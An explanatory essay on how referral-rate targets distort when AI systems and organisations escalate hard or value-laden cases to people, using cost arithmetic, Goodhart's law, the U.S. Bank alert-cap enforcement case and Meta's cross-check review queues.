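# How referral-rate targets distort when AI systems and organisations refer hard questions to people

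## What a referral threshold is for, and how a target changes it

A referral happens when a person or system that could have decided a case alone passes it to a person, or to a more senior person. Family doctors refer patients to hospital specialists, bank software refers unusual payments to investigators, and AI systems that moderate posts or answer customers refer some of their cases to human staff. Referrals are also called escalations or deferrals, and in banking they are usually called alerts. The first person or system to see a case is the gatekeeper. Gatekeepers are needed because reviewers' capacity, the time they have for referred cases, is too limited for them to review every case.

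So the gatekeeper needs a rule, called the trigger, for which cases to pass on. The trigger can be a list of topics, a doctor's habit of mind, or a formula that gives each case a score. A trigger that uses a formula also has a threshold, and it refers every case that scores at or above it. If the threshold is 700, a payment that scores 700 goes to an investigator and one that scores 699 goes through. Rewriting the formula takes specialists, but moving the threshold takes only a moment, so the threshold is the natural thing to adjust when the queue gets too long.

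Many cases deserve referral because somebody needs to find something out. Others deserve it because they raise an unsettled value question, meaning a question about what ought to be done that existing rules, past decisions and informed people do not answer in one way. Suppose a family sets up an AI assistant to answer their mother's messages while they are at work. She has dementia, and most of her questions are easy, such as what day it is or when the nurse comes. One morning she asks when her husband will be home. He died four years ago. If the assistant tells her so, she hears of his death as if for the first time, and may do so again tomorrow. If it tells her he is out, it lies to someone who trusts it. Thoughtful carers disagree about which to do, the family has never discussed it, and more information about the husband would not help, so a good trigger would send the question to her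 daughter.

A referral-rate target is the number or share of cases that the gatekeeper is supposed to refer, set as a cap, a floor or a goal. Some organisations instead set a target for the cases that aren't referred. Call centres, for example, use the containment rate, which is the share of customer contacts that end without reaching a human agent. These targets help organisations plan staffing. Problems start when people tune the threshold to hit the target, because the threshold is meant to separate the cases that need another person from the cases that don't.

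### Being unsure, and there being no agreed answer

Most automatic triggers use a confidence score, the system's estimate of how likely its answer is to be right. *Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to papers by C. K. Chow from 1957 and 1970. It describes the standard design as a predictor, which gives an answer, and a rejector, which withholds the answer when it is likely to be wrong. A stricter rejector leaves fewer errors among the remaining answers but more cases for somebody else to handle. The paper also distinguishes novelty rejection, for cases unlike anything in the training data, from ambiguity rejection, for cases in a region where near-identical cases have different labels.

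Ambiguity in this sense is the classical theory's closest equivalent to an unsettled question, but the two are not very similar. Labels can overlap because the labellers made mistakes or because they hold different values, and there is a right answer for a reviewer to recover only in the first case. The assistant in the example can check the calendar if it is unsure whether the nurse comes at ten or eleven, but it has no comparable record that would settle its question about the husband.

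In one inexpensive commercial system, confidence scores did not reflect how much people disagreed. Yadav (2026), in *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, ran the system on 142,658 online comments. Several people had already rated each comment as toxic or not, so the share who said "toxic" showed how divided they were. The system's uncertainty had essentially no correlation with the raters' disagreement (−0.04). The system gave one sarcastic comment a 0.96 probability of being toxic, though only 30 percent of raters had called it toxic. A rule that refers low-confidence cases to people would have missed that comment, along with much of the satire and coded language that divided the raters.

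Yadav got a much better signal from the same system by asking it six narrower questions about each comment (is it a threat, is it an insult, and so on) and measuring how many of the answers were borderline. That measure correlated with disagreement at 0.60, but it did little better than chance on hate-speech data from another platform.

In Yadav's own comparison, however, the confidence of specialist toxicity classifiers did track disagreement, though the classifiers that did best had trained on the same collection of comments. Yadav also reports that the strongest language models do not need the six-question remedy. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026), a study of automated scoring in education, found that three small language models were all less confident where human scorers had split. One model's average confidence fell from 0.909 on unanimous cases to 0.833 on split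 ones, but another's fell only from 0.994 to 0.980. A trigger that refers anything under 0.95 would not refer the second model's average split case.

Nothing in the design of a confidence score guarantees that it tracks disagreement among people, so the link needs to be checked for each model and each kind of case. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, give the example of a case on which people divide 60 to 40. A model that picks the majority answer with 100 percent confidence is perfectly calibrated, because the majority answer counts as correct, but its confidence is useless as a report of how people divide. Ni and colleagues tested models of up to 671 billion parameters and found that those trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers were worse at predicting the split where people strongly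 disagreed. These models did better in only 18 percent of the matched comparisons there. In a small hand-read sample, they mostly predicted as if everyone would apply the written guideline in the same way.

Language models also understate the variation in people's moral views. *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (2025) compared models' moral ratings with two international surveys. The models' ratings varied less across cultures than people's did, especially on sexuality and the family. A referral trigger based on such ratings would treat some contested questions as settled.

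### The cost-based rule

Set values aside for a moment and take a case with a right answer. The system is right with probability p. A wrong decision costs w, a correct one costs nothing, and a referral costs c whatever happens. If the system decides, the expected cost is (1 − p) × w. If it refers, the cost is c. Referral is cheaper when

(1 − p) × w > c, which rearranges to p < 1 − c/w.

With w = 100 and c = 5, the cut-off is 1 − 0.05 = 0.95. This is equivalent to a threshold of 0.05 under the earlier definition, where the score is the chance of error, 1 − p. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) prove in *Act or Escalate?* that this cut-off has a lower expected cost than any other, provided that the system's estimate of p is accurate.

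Suppose reviewers are getting too many cases, and a manager lowers the cut-off from 0.95 to 0.80 to meet a referral target. Nothing changes for cases below 0.80 or above 0.95, but the system now decides the cases in between, which it used to refer. Deciding one of these cases costs 10 on average at p = 0.90 and 20 at p = 0.80, while referring it costs 5. If 1,000 cases are spread evenly between the two cut-offs, the average p is 0.875, so about 125 of the decisions are wrong, at a cost of 12,500. Referring all 1,000 would have cost 5,000, so the lower cut-off shortens the queue by 1,000 cases but adds 7,500 to the total cost.

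The lower cut-off would be exactly right if a referral cost 20 instead of 5, or if a wrong decision cost 25 instead of 100, so the manager has in effect changed one of these costs without saying which. This can be reasonable. When reviewers are fully booked, a referral costs more than the reviewer's time because it displaces another case. Algorithms that take a workload limit as an input calculate this extra cost explicitly, but when a manager sets a target, usually nobody does.

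The rule leans on two assumptions. It treats the reviewer as infallible. If reviewers get 3 percent of cases wrong, a referral really costs 5 + 3 = 8, and the cut-off drops to 0.92. It also needs an honest p. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju show that a constant bias in the estimate moves the effective cut-off by the same amount, so a system that overrates itself by 15 points behaves as if someone had lowered its cut-off from 0.95 to 0.80. The damage is the same as in the manager's case, and there isn't even a memo to find. (In their experiments, language models also differed widely in the cut-offs that their behaviour implied.)

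### What would p mean for a value question?

The rule needs a probability of being right. For the message about the dead husband, right according to whom?

Suppose informed people divide 60 to 40 on a question, and a system gives the answer the 60 percent prefer, with w = 100 and c = 5 as before. If "right" means agreeing with the majority, p is 1 and the system should decide. If it means agreeing with an informed person picked at random, p is 0.6, deciding has an expected loss of 40, and the system should refer. If it means agreeing with whoever will review the case, p depends on who is on shift. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju use something like the third definition, since their model defines the correct answer as the preference of the human who delegated the task. That is reasonable for an assistant with one employer, but not for a platform or a hospital, where the reviewers disagree.

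The majority reading also has a defect, which *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) shows with an imaginary perfect classifier. The paper takes a set of sentence pairs, each labelled by 100 people, and gives the classifier the exact vote shares as its probabilities. Yet the classifier's calibration error against the majority label was 0.25, worse than the 0.14 of an ordinary trained model. Where 60 people in 100 chose a label, the classifier's confidence is 0.6, but that label is the majority label every time, so it scores as underconfident on the usual test. Engineers who train a system to do well on that test are training it to hide disagreement. The sentences concerned logical implication, not ethics, but the arithmetic doesn't depend on the subject.

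Even once p is defined, the cost-based rule can favour referring less contested cases. In Yadav's main cost settings, leaving a toxic comment up costs 5, removing a harmless one costs 1, and a referral costs 0.5. The share of raters who call a comment toxic stands in for the probability that it is. When raters split evenly, removing the comment has an expected cost of 0.5, the same as a referral, so referring it saves nothing. Referral saves the most when only a sixth of the raters call a comment toxic, even though the other five-sixths agree that it isn't. Leaving that comment up and removing it each have an expected cost of about 0.83, so a referral saves about 0.33. The most divisive comments are the most worth referring only when the two kinds of mistake cost about the same, and in content moderation they rarely do.

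The formula probably leaves out authority. Yadav treats a referral as a shift of responsibility to someone entitled to make policy, and notes that there may be no objective truth for that person to recover. The daughter in the example should decide, even though she is no better than the assistant at predicting the correct answer. The formula could include a further penalty for whenever the system settles an unsettled question by itself, but the trigger would then need a score for how unsettled the question is, which p does not measure.

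Banks and screening programmes mostly avoid this difficulty, because an investigation may confirm a fraud and a biopsy may confirm a cancer, which shows afterwards which cases the gatekeeper should have referred. Most of the evidence on referral targets comes from settings like these. It is useful for understanding what targets do to a queue of cases, but less useful for understanding how anyone would notice those effects when the cases are about values.

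### The rate stays at 3 percent

A hypothetical system without these problems scores cases by how unsettled they are, and ranks every unsettled case above every settled one. It receives 10,000 cases a month, of which 300 are unsettled, and its managers set a referral target of 3 percent. They put the threshold just under the 300th-highest score, so reviewers receive all 300 unsettled cases and no others.

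The next month a new law comes into force, or a war breaks out, and 900 cases are unsettled. To stay on target, the managers raise the threshold so that only the top 300 are referred. The system decides the other 600 itself when it should have referred them, so they are missed referrals. Later, only 100 cases are unsettled, and the managers lower the threshold to fill the quota. Reviewers then receive those 100 and another 200 that already had a settled answer.

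| Unsettled cases | Cases referred | Missed referrals | Settled cases referred | Referral rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 300 | 0 | 0 | 3% |
| 900 | 300 | 600 | 0 | 3% |
| 100 | 300 | 0 | 200 | 3% |

Managers see the last column. Had they left the threshold where it was in the first month, the rate would have risen from 3 percent to 9 and then fallen to 1, and anyone watching would have known that something had happened. Holding the rate constant hides that change. It also makes the treatment of a case depend on which other cases arrive that month, so a message from a woman with dementia goes to a person in a quiet month but would get an automatic reply in a busy one.

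The failure in the quiet month is easier to notice than the one in the busy month. In the quiet month, reviewers can tell that they are getting easy cases, and the overturn rate, the share of referred cases in which the reviewer reverses the first decision, will probably fall. In the busy month, every case the reviewers see is a real dilemma, so the trigger appears to them to be working well. The 600 missed referrals are among the 9,700 cases that nobody reviewed. Finding them requires below-threshold testing, which means reviewing a sample of the cases that the trigger did not refer. Here about 6 percent of the unreferred cases are unsettled, so a random sample of 200 should include about a dozen.

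The target can still be reasonable, because three times as many referrals need three times as much reviewing, and there may not be enough reviewers. A cap can honestly reflect how many cases an organisation is able to review. But somebody should then count and report the 600 unsettled cases that weren't referred, since a 3 percent referral rate doesn't show that every unsettled case was referred. The target does no harm as long as about 3 percent of cases really are unsettled each month, which is presumably why it seemed like a good idea.

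### Five hundred easy questions

The other distortion needs no change in the world. It comes from differences in what referrals cost.

Suppose reviewers have 1,000 minutes. An easy question takes them 2 minutes, and their answer is worth 1 unit of value. A hard question takes 40 minutes, and their answer is worth 40 units. To maximise the number of referrals, the organisation would send 500 easy questions, for a total value of 500. It would get the most value, 1,000, by sending 25 hard questions instead.

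A minute spent on a hard question yields 1 unit of value, while a minute spent on an easy one yields half a unit. But a hard question takes 40 minutes and an easy one takes 2, so replacing one hard question with 20 easy ones adds 19 referrals to the count and loses 20 units of value.

Higher targets do more harm. With a floor of 100 referrals, the best available mix is 21 hard questions and 80 easy ones, worth 920, which is a modest loss. With a floor of 300, it is 10 hard and 300 easy, worth 700. The hard questions disappear entirely only when the floor reaches 500. None of this requires cheating. An engineer who tries different triggers and keeps whichever gives the most referrals within the reviewing budget will end up with one that refers easy questions, without having decided to prefer them.

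The count is a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of the thing one cares about. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth asks when maximising a proxy does harm. One kind he describes is like the count: the true value is a weighted sum, and the proxy adds up the same items without the weights. His main results concern proxies that ignore some feature altogether. In his model, resources are finite and more of one thing means less of another, so maximising such a proxy drives every ignored feature to its lowest possible level. His example is a university department that maximises its publication count and stops caring whether the papers are original. For referrals, the ignored feature might be the thought a reviewer gives to each case. Neth adds that maximising such a proxy isn't always harmful. The ignored feature may already be close to its lowest level, and sometimes the same choice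 maximises both the proxy and the true value, as it would for referrals if every question took the same time and were worth the same.

Counting value instead would require somebody to supply figures like the 40. *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) lists disputed goals and the pull of whatever is easy to measure among the standard sources of bad metrics. Both problems affect unsettled value questions. Minutes and referrals come straight from the system log, but the reviewers may disagree as much about how much it matters that a person answered the question about the husband as they do about the answer.

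### Goodhart's law

What happens to the referral rate and the referral count is an example of what economists call Goodhart's law. Charles Goodhart, an adviser at the Bank of England, wrote a paper on British experience for a Reserve Bank of Australia conference on monetary economics, held in Sydney in July 1975. In it he said that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" when someone puts pressure on it to control something.

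Goodhart's remark was about measures of the money supply. In a later account, which a blog reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), he recalls that central banks in the early 1970s wanted to control inflation and looked for a measure of the money supply to guide their policy. Each country tended to choose the one that had moved most steadily with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdowns seemed worst for the measures the banks had chosen. He had meant the remark as a joke. The best-known version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is a later paraphrase by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, following Keith Hoskin, as McIntyre (2000) records.

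The catchy paraphrase lumps together different mechanisms. A Goodhart effect occurs when using a proxy as a target weakens its link to what it stood for. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) divides these effects into four types, three of which are enough to analyse referral targets.

Fixing the referral rate is an example of what "Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law" calls metric manipulation, a causal Goodhart effect in which someone sets the metric directly without changing what it measured. The paper's example is a teacher who changes the grades. Before the target, managers could tell from a rate of 3 percent roughly how many unsettled cases had come in. Once they move the threshold to hold the rate at 3 percent, they can't, because the rate stays the same however many come in.

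Referrals of quick questions fit best under the regressional type. Anyone who selects for a high proxy score also selects for whatever separates the proxy from the goal. In Manheim's example, tall people are better at basketball on average, but the very tallest are unlikely to be the very best. A referral count can be high because the trigger finds many questions that a person should answer, or because the questions are quick to handle, and strong pressure to raise the count brings in the quick ones. The fit is loose because the simplest regressional model has random noise where this example has a systematic difference in the time questions take. As usual, the remedy is a measure closer to the goal.

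Deliberate gaming belongs to the adversarial type, in which a second party responds to the metric to serve its own aims. A clerk with a quota to fill splits one question into three referrals. A customer types "lawyer" after learning that the word brings a human to the line. *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) models the customer's side. In the model, people know the scoring formula and can falsify its inputs at some cost, and they put the most effort into the inputs that carry the most weight. A statistician who knows those costs can predict the falsification and subtract it. Falsifying then gains nobody anything, but everyone still has to do it to keep up. The correction fails if the statistician doesn't know the costs well.

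These effects are hard to catch from inside an organisation because of the authorities who set the target. Goodhart observes in his recollections that they also want to show that they have met it, and may hold back when they see others manipulating the result. A manager who has just reported a referral rate of exactly 3 percent has little to gain from checking a sample of the 9,700 cases that were not referred.

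## A US bank that set its alert limits by staff numbers

For about five years U.S. Bank, the fifth-largest bank in the United States, checked samples of alerts that fell just outside its limits, which nobody would normally have reviewed. For some of the rules it tested, as many as four in five of the sampled alerts should have led to a report to the government. The bank had too few investigators to act on these findings, and in April 2012 it stopped checking the samples.

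The bank's internal records are public because its parent company, U.S. Bancorp, settled a criminal case in February 2018. U.S. Bancorp accepted as accurate the *Statement of Facts* from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, which quotes the bank's memos, emails and minutes. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the part of the US Treasury that receives banks' reports of suspicious activity, issued its *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018) the same day. Prosecutors and regulators chose what to quote, so the employees have little chance to explain themselves in these documents.

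### How a payment reaches an investigator

Under the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 and its regulations, a US bank must file a suspicious activity report when it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that a transaction of at least $5,000 involves illegal money, is part of a plan to evade the law, or has no apparent lawful purpose. The bank has to decide whether the transaction has a reasonable innocent explanation, but it doesn't have to prove a crime. To make that decision, someone has to read through the account and perhaps ask the branch about the customer's business.

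U.S. Bank had more than 3,100 branches, too many for people to read every payment. In April 2004 it began using SearchSpace, a commercial monitoring system, to select payments for review. One of the system's tools, the Security Blanket, scored each transaction monthly by how unusual it was for that customer. A $9,000 cash withdrawal would presumably score high for a retired teacher who usually takes out $100 a week, and much lower for a used-car dealer. From 2005 the bank also used Queries, rules that searched the same data for signs of suspicious activity. Both tools produced alerts, which an investigator could close or turn into a report.

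The Security Blanket's score was a proxy for money laundering from the start. Unusual payments are often innocent (the teacher may be buying a car), and a launderer who moves the same sum every week looks ordinary. The Queries could catch some of what the score missed.

### From 1,500 alerts a month to 500

The bank followed the vendor's recommendation to set the Security Blanket to produce a fixed number of alerts each month, instead of using a threshold that matched some level of risk. A fixed number is both a maximum and a minimum, like the 3 percent target in the earlier example.

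The bank then lowered the number from 1,500 a month in 2004 to 500 by 2009, although it was growing. In project memoranda, it usually justified the cuts by pointing out that Queries were more likely to find suspicious activity, so investigators should spend their time on those. This justification was weak because the bank had only 22 Queries and also capped the six that usually produced the most alerts.

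Staffing explains the limits better. For much of the period the bank had 25 to 30 investigators, and in 2012, when it had more than $340 billion in assets, it had 32. Compliance and personnel staff complained that it paid investigators less than the market rate and that competitors were hiring them away. As early as 2005, an internal document described the limits as "increasingly based on staffing levels" and called this a "risk item". In July 2010 employees proposed reviewing accounts for which the bank had received subpoenas and other legal demands, a change they expected to add 340 alerts a month. The anti-money-laundering officer, who ran the department, answered that this was "not practical to take on UNTIL the staff is there to work them".

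That officer had been asking for more staff. In a December 2009 memo to the chief compliance officer, he projected increases from 2007 to 2009 of 47 percent in suspicious activity reports, 123 percent in law-enforcement inquiries and 160 percent in recommendations to close accounts, while staff had grown by 15.6 percent. He asked for a meeting and got no answer. He wrote again in April 2010, and several months later the bank hired two more investigators.

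### Testing below the line

The same memo contained a result that worried him more than the workload did. Since at least 2007, the bank had been running below-threshold tests on several of its Queries. Staff sampled alerts that fell just outside the limit, within 10 percent of it according to the memo, and investigators reviewed them like any others. Staff then calculated what share of the sample had led to a suspicious activity report.

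If hardly any of the cases sampled from below the threshold should have been referred, the threshold is low enough. If many should have been, the obvious response is to lower it and sample again below the new threshold, repeating this until the share is too small to justify further investigation. This way of looking for missed referrals takes little work, because it needs only a few dozen cases.

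By October 2009 the bank had tested 47 items, of which 17 led to a report. The memo gives this as 26 percent, but 17 out of 47 is 36 percent. The count could be wrong instead, since 12 out of 47 would be 26 percent. If the 47 items were a random sample, the true rate could have been anywhere from about a quarter to a half. Even a quarter is high for alerts the bank would normally have ignored, and the officer warned that a regulator "could very easily argue" for investigating more of them.

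The later results were worse. In November 2011 the employee who ran the tests told the officer that the four Queries being tested had averaged between 30 and 80 percent over the past year. FinCEN gives the overall average as 50 percent. Members of the bank's tuning committee, which set the alert limits, wanted to lower them, but the bank didn't have enough investigators to handle more alerts.

These percentages apply only to alerts near the line. Alerts far below it would probably lead to fewer reports, so applying 50 percent to every alert the bank ignored would probably overstate the number of missed reports. The percentages also depend on the judgment of the bank's own investigators, who file a report when they find activity suspicious, whether or not a court later finds a crime. This makes the method easier to apply to unsettled value questions than one that needs a confirmed answer,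 because reviewers could read a sample of unreferred cases and count those they would have wanted to see. But they may disagree about which cases to count, since they would not have a legal standard like the one the bank's investigators applied.

### Why the testing stopped

The bank ended below-threshold testing in April 2012. The reason recorded in the minutes was that a "majority" of the customers the tests had flagged would eventually move above the threshold, and investigators would see them then.

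This explanation was untrue, and the people involved knew it was weak. The employee who came up with it admitted to the author of the minutes that it rested on a small sample, in which fewer than half the customers had moved above the threshold. It also ignored the delay for those who did. He thought they could argue that "at least some" would move up. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, the main reason was that the tests kept finding suspicious activity that the bank lacked the resources to deal with. The author of the minutes left this out partly because the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the bank's main regulator, could ask to read them.

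The OCC's examiner had repeatedly warned bank officials not to fit the monitoring to the size of the staff. In 2008 and 2010 the bank gave the OCC documents that contained monthly alert targets and results from the below-threshold tests. It didn't disclose that staffing determined the limits, even when the OCC asked how it managed alerts. A regulator can't tell from a target of 500 alone whether a bank based it on risk or on staff numbers.

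### The quota becomes a score

A new anti-money-laundering officer arrived in July 2012 and ordered an end to the limits on Security Blanket alerts. In February 2013 the bank replaced the fixed limit with score thresholds, which it had chosen to reproduce the old limit of 500 and kept unchanged from month to month. The system went on producing roughly 500 alerts a month, with totals between 380 and 610.

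A bank can easily set such a threshold by ranking last month's transactions from highest to lowest score and using the 500th score. If customers behave much as they did before, about 500 transactions will reach the threshold next month too. The threshold looks like a judgement about risk, although nobody has assessed how risky transactions with that score are.

Suppose that a bank's scores run up to 1,000 and that investigating everything for a month would give these results (the figures are invented):

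| Score | Transactions a month | Share that would lead to a report | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 and above | 500 | 40% | 200 |
| 850 to 899 | 700 | 30% | 210 |
| 800 to 849 | 1,100 | 10% | 110 |
| 750 to 799 | 2,000 | 2% | 40 |

A bank that thinks an alert is worth investigating if it has at least a one in ten chance of leading to a report would set its threshold at 800, investigate 2,300 alerts and file 520 reports. A bank with enough staff for only 500 alerts would set its threshold at 900 and file 200 reports. Both banks use a fixed score, so an outsider who sees only the settings can't tell which one based its threshold on staff numbers. A below-threshold test would reveal the difference, because about 30 percent of the alerts sampled from just under 900 would lead to reports.

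The change had some effect because a fixed score, unlike a quota, lets the number of alerts rise in an unusual month, and in one month it reached 610. But a fixed score that is set too high misses cases every month, and the bank made no further adjustments for risk. A steady count doesn't prove that anything is wrong, since a threshold chosen for good reasons would also produce a fairly steady count if customers' behaviour were steady. To tell whether the threshold is sound, someone has to ask how the bank chose it and check the activity that scored below it. By February 2013 the bank had not tested below any threshold for ten months, and its earlier tests had covered Queries, not the Security Blanket.

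The bank also kept its caps on Queries until 2014. Several Queries about wire transfers didn't need a strict threshold, because staff chose which alerts to investigate after the software had produced them. The wire report for June 2013 listed more than 57,000 customers, perhaps including some duplicates, and fewer than 100 received an investigative review. A referral rate that counts alerts when the software creates them would include tens of thousands that nobody investigated.

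FinCEN found that another rule prevented an account from producing a new Query alert if it had produced one in the past 90 days, however suspicious the new activity was and even if the first alert had led to a report. According to a limited review of three Queries in 2013, this rule had suppressed an estimated 6,888 "productive" alerts.

### What turned up later

In 2013 the new officers prepared a presentation for the chief executive that warned of "[m]anipulation of system output through use of alert caps". The chief compliance officer they had succeeded, who still oversaw the programme, removed the references to caps from the draft. The OCC learned of the practice in early 2014, when a new examiner who had once worked at the bank found evidence that it was restricting the alerts it investigated. The bank hired outside lawyers to review its practices in June 2014 and entered into a consent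 order with the OCC in October 2015.

Under the order, the bank reviewed old transactions, mostly from a period of only about six months for each failing, but generated 24,179 additional alerts and filed 2,121 late reports on transactions worth about $719 million. FinCEN attributes 1,528 of these reports, covering over $318 million, to alerts suppressed by the limits. The rest came from two other failings, inadequate checks on high-risk customers and a failure to monitor money transfers by people without an account at the bank.

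The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York announced a $528 million settlement in *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against U.S. Bancorp*, made up of a $453 million forfeiture and a $75 million payment to the OCC. FinCEN set its own penalty at $185 million but agreed to treat it as satisfied if the bank paid $70 million and U.S. Bancorp paid what it owed prosecutors, which brought the total to $598 million. The total was not for the alert limits alone, because one of the two criminal charges concerned the bank's failure to report Scott Tucker, a payday lender who moved the proceeds of an illegal business through its accounts.

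By the time of the settlement, the bank had replaced SearchSpace and spent more than $200 million on its programme. It had also increased its compliance staff by 156 percent and had 228 employees whose duties included investigating alerts.

### A limit can still be reasonable

No bank can investigate everything its software flags. This bank had about 30 investigators, so the June 2013 wire report alone would have given each of them around 1,900 customers to review in a month. Most alerts are also false alarms. The 24,179 alerts from the review of old transactions led to 2,121 reports, or about nine per hundred alerts. If a bank sets its thresholds too low, its investigators will spend more time on harmless payments and have less for the serious ones.

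U.S. Bank's wish to concentrate on the more productive alerts was sound. If staff numbers are fixed, investigators should spend their time on the alerts most likely to matter. Below-threshold testing helps to find those alerts, so stopping the tests made it harder for the bank to use its existing investigators well. Suppose 80 percent of the alerts just below one Query's threshold lead to reports, but only 30 percent of those around another's do. Moving investigators' time from the second Query to the first will then produce more reports with the same staff, as long as the alerts take about equally long. U.S. Bank's own range of 30 to 80 percent suggests that it might have found more suspicious activity without hiring anyone.

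The number of reports is an imperfect goal, too. In the review of old transactions, 162 reports on high-risk customers and cash services covered more than $380 million, while 431 reports on money transfers covered about $12 million. The first group averaged over $2 million per report and the second about $28,000. A manager who wanted as many reports as possible would value the two kinds equally. Dollar value is also an imperfect measure, since a small transfer can fund serious harm.

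### Attempts to write a rule

In 2015, the New York Department of Financial Services proposed a ban on staff-driven limits, but it dropped the ban from the final rule in 2016. The department's *Banking Division Transaction Monitoring and Filtering Program Requirements and Certifications* compares the two texts. The proposal would have forbidden an institution to change its monitoring programme because it "does not have the resources to review the number of alerts". The final text instead requires institutions that have found areas in need of material improvement to document those areas and the planned repairs, and to keep the documents ready for inspection. It also requires institutions to fund a compliant programme and to keep analysing whether their thresholds are still relevant. The rule, Part 504 of the state's banking regulations, covers institutions that New York charters or licenses,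 so it would not have applied to U.S. Bank, which has a national charter.

The deleted clause would have covered cuts like the one from 1,500 alerts to 500. It's less clear that it would have covered the failure to lower a threshold after bad test results, because a bank that leaves its threshold alone has changed nothing. A duty to keep records would in principle cover both cases, but it depends on the records being honest, and the tuning committee's minutes of April 2012 were not.

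In 2018 FinCEN noted that it had already told the industry that it considered capping alerts by staff numbers reckless. Federal policy has since put more weight on the argument about low-value alerts. In April 2026 FinCEN proposed a rule under which banks would direct more attention and resources to higher-risk customers and activities than to lower-risk ones, as a January 2021 law requires (FinCEN, 2026). FinCEN accepts in the proposal that no institution can detect and report every potentially illicit transaction. Once a bank has properly set up its programme, only "significant or systemic" failures to carry it out would justify enforcement or major supervisory action.

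The proposal gives banks more freedom to decide where their investigators spend their time, but it would not obviously have excused U.S. Bank. Examiners would still ask whether a bank allocates its resources according to a reasonable assessment of its risks. They would also ask whether it has failed to address resource problems that it knows about, or should know about, and that could stop the programme from working. The 2009 memo and the 2011 test results would show that U.S. Bank knew. If a bank had never tested below its thresholds, examiners would have no such evidence and would have to argue that it should have known.

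Comments on the proposal closed on 9 June 2026, and in July the Federal Reserve issued a matching proposal for the banks it supervises. Law firm Morrison Foerster's newsletter, *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026), still described the rules as proposals in late October, and no final rule appears to have followed by early December. FinCEN's draft rule would take effect 12 months after the agency issues the final version, according to the consultancy K2 Integrity (2026). If FinCEN keeps that delay, banks would not have to comply before December 2027.

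## Meta's queues for second review of posts

Moderators at Meta, the company that owns Facebook and Instagram, sometimes face the question of whether a post that breaks a rule should stay up because the public ought to see it. They have no legal standard for this, unlike bank investigators deciding whether an account is suspicious. Meta lets only a few specialists answer the question. For most users, a post's chance of reaching those specialists has depended on how much reviewing time Meta had to spare.

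Much of what outsiders know about these queues comes from the Oversight Board, a body that Meta created to review its moderation decisions. In 2021 a former employee, Frances Haugen, disclosed documents about cross-check, a programme that gave prominent accounts special treatment, and Meta then asked the Board to examine it. The Board's *Policy advisory opinion on Meta's cross-check program*, published in December 2022, rests largely on Meta's own figures. Meta answered 58 of the Board's 74 questions in full and refused to identify the accounts on the programme's list.

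Cross-check gives some posts a second review after a moderator or an automatic system decides they break a rule, but before Meta removes them or covers them with a warning screen. It is meant to prevent wrongful removals, so it does nothing about harmful posts that the first review wrongly clears. Meta was attempting about 100 million enforcement actions a day at the time. As the Board points out, even 99 percent accuracy would have meant a million mistakes a day.

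### Rules that only specialists may apply

Meta expects most of its moderators to apply its rules as written and not to guess what a user meant, because it thinks guessing would make decisions subjective and inconsistent. Some rules can't work that way, so Meta reserves them for specialists, and the Board calls these escalation-only policies. One is the newsworthiness allowance, which lets a post that breaks a rule stay up if Meta finds it in the public interest. Another, the "spirit of the policy" allowance, allows posts that break a rule's wording but not its purpose. Others are prohibitions that Meta needs outside information to enforce, such as the one on violent threats against law enforcement officials.

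Suppose someone posts a video of soldiers shooting unarmed prisoners. The victims' families may come across it, but it may also be the only evidence of a war crime. A moderator who applies the wording of a rule against graphic violence would take it down. A specialist would have to weigh its value as evidence against the families' distress, and which matters more is an unsettled question of values.

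In its reply to the Board, Meta defended the restriction by saying that larger groups of reviewers apply context-dependent rules less well and less consistently. That is plausible, since thousands of moderators would probably disagree about what is newsworthy. But the first moderator then has to recognise that a post might deserve an exception that he or she cannot grant. If nobody recognises this, Meta judges the post as if the exception did not exist.

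When Meta briefed the Board, cross-check was sending about 0.01 percent of the content Meta had identified for enforcement to the reviewers who could apply these rules. At 100 million enforcement attempts a day, that would be about 10,000 posts a day. The real number may have been lower. Meta's *Reviewing high-impact content accurately via our cross-check system* reports only several thousand cross-check reviews a day in late 2021, most of them in a queue that rarely led to those reviewers.

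The 0.01 percent figure doesn't prove that Meta referred too few posts, because a great many removals are presumably spam or plain violations that no exception would save. To find the right figure, Meta would need below-threshold tests like U.S. Bank's, with specialists reviewing a sample of Meta's ordinary removals. In an earlier case, the Oversight Board had asked Meta to keep auditing a representative sample of its automated removals. Meta indicated that it had done this or was already doing it, but according to the Board, Meta published nothing to demonstrate this.

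The specialists on the Early Response Team could apply every rule and grant exceptions, but they had no expertise in particular languages or regions. They often couldn't read the posts themselves, so they worked from translations and notes supplied by Meta's regional reviewers, who had no authority to grant exceptions.

### Guaranteed review for listed accounts

A post was most certain to reach the Early Response Team if the account that published it was on a list. Meta called this route Early Response Secondary Review and has since renamed it. In October 2021 the list included about 660,000 users, pages and other entities, among them governments, news organisations, advertisers, celebrities and some human rights defenders. Until September 2020 most Meta employees could add an account to it.

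When the first review found that a listed account's post broke a rule, the post stayed up and went to a regional reviewer. If that reviewer agreed, the post went to the Early Response Team, which could remove it, consult Meta's legal, policy and communications staff, or pass it to senior executives. A post could go through five reviews, including the first, before Meta acted.

If a single reviewer found no violation, the process ended and the post stayed up. Suppose each reviewer has a 10 percent chance of wrongly clearing a post that breaks the rules, and reviewers err independently. One further review would then wrongly clear 10 percent of such posts, while four further reviews would clear about 34 percent. Extra reviews also make it less likely that posts that break no rules are removed, which was Meta's aim. Meta told the Board that it generally considered preventing wrongful removals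 more important than limiting views of harmful posts, because of "the perception of censorship".

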